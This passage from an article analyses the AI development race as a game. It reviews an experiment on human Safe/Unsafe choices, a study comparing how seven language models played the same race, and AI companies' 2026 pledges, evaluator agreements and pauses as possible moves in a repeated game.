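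The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 2.4 times as high. Players of a repeated game should respond to each other this way, but the researchers found the pattern in exploratory analysis and warn that it doesn't establish a cause. In a model that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the estimated effect was less than half as large as in a comparable model that didn't, and it was no longer clearly significant. Some of the pattern may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to choose Unsafe from the start.

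The evidence is weaker still for the claim in the paper's title that falling behind drives unsafe development. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both players chose Safe, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was the opposite, and those who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

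The experiment also leaves out the main reason for restraint in the other models. A setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model ruins both firms. The experiment therefore can't show whether people hold back when their choices endanger a rival, or when a rival's choices endanger them.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race and compared their choices with the human players'. The table shows how often some of them chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

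| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

People and models played in different ways that the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. The opponent's last move best predicted the next move of people and Claude Sonnet 5, while the distance between the two players best predicted GPT-5-nano's. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but about half of its games matched none of the common patterns the researchers identified, all of which people used.

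The wording of the instructions often affected the models' choices more than the game did. Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive they represented was cautious or liked taking risks. Replacing the most cautious description with the least cautious one raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

A model can also give a sensible-looking answer without understanding the game. The researchers tested how well a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a round had changed the players' positions only 22 per cent of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. They didn't give this test to the seven models in the main comparison, which may have understood the race somewhat or much better.

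Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models. Adding competitors produced no steady rise in Unsafe choices, though it also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions. The researchers describe all their findings as exploratory. The results are weak evidence of how AI companies will behave, and they are a good reason not to use language models as stand-ins for companies or governments when studying the race.

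### Pledges and pauses in 2026

If we treat AI companies' announcements as moves in a game, their conduct in 2026 offers some evidence about whether the race is a one-shot or a repeated game. A move can support cooperation in a repeated game if rivals can see it and it depends on what they do. It also helps if the move is reversible, because that makes going first less dangerous.

Amodei publicly called for a joint slowdown, conditional on others joining, and the heads of three rival companies publicly agreed. Such statements matter little in a Prisoner's Dilemma and more in a stag hunt or in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model. But agreeing committed the companies to nothing, so one that intended to race would have had the same reason to agree.

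OpenAI's pledge to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators is closer to a move in a repeated game, because one company offered something and its rival responded in kind. Either company could later withdraw its evaluators' access, but others would probably notice, and the withdrawal would be a warning. The pledges cover what rivals can find out, though, not how fast anyone develops AI. A company could admit evaluators and keep racing while they watch. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts that companies would do this if the danger is too low to make them prefer pacing.

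Both companies also paused some of their work during 2026. A pause is easy to reverse, but outsiders usually have to take the company's word for how much has stopped. A company that pauses because its own systems have behaved dangerously is protecting itself, and would do the same if the game were played only once. Such a pause suggests that racing at full speed isn't always the most profitable choice, but it isn't evidence of reciprocity. To show reciprocity, a company would have to make its pause depend on what its rivals did and say what would lead it to resume.

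The White House accord with AI companies and the dialogue between the United States and China are harder to interpret as moves in the game, because neither is a change of pace that a rival could observe and copy. They could still affect the game by making later moves easier to check. Abraham and colleagues argue that even aligned interests won't produce cooperation without ways to share information and verify commitments. In an open letter that Fudenberg and Koh cite, more than 1,300 people had asked the American government for something similar, support for an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI.

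A harder test would come if a company found that it could pull well ahead before anyone noticed. If it expected the race to continue for years, it would still have a reason to hold back, because its rivals would eventually find out and respond. It would not have that reason if it expected its lead to be permanent, and its public conduct until then could look the same in either case.
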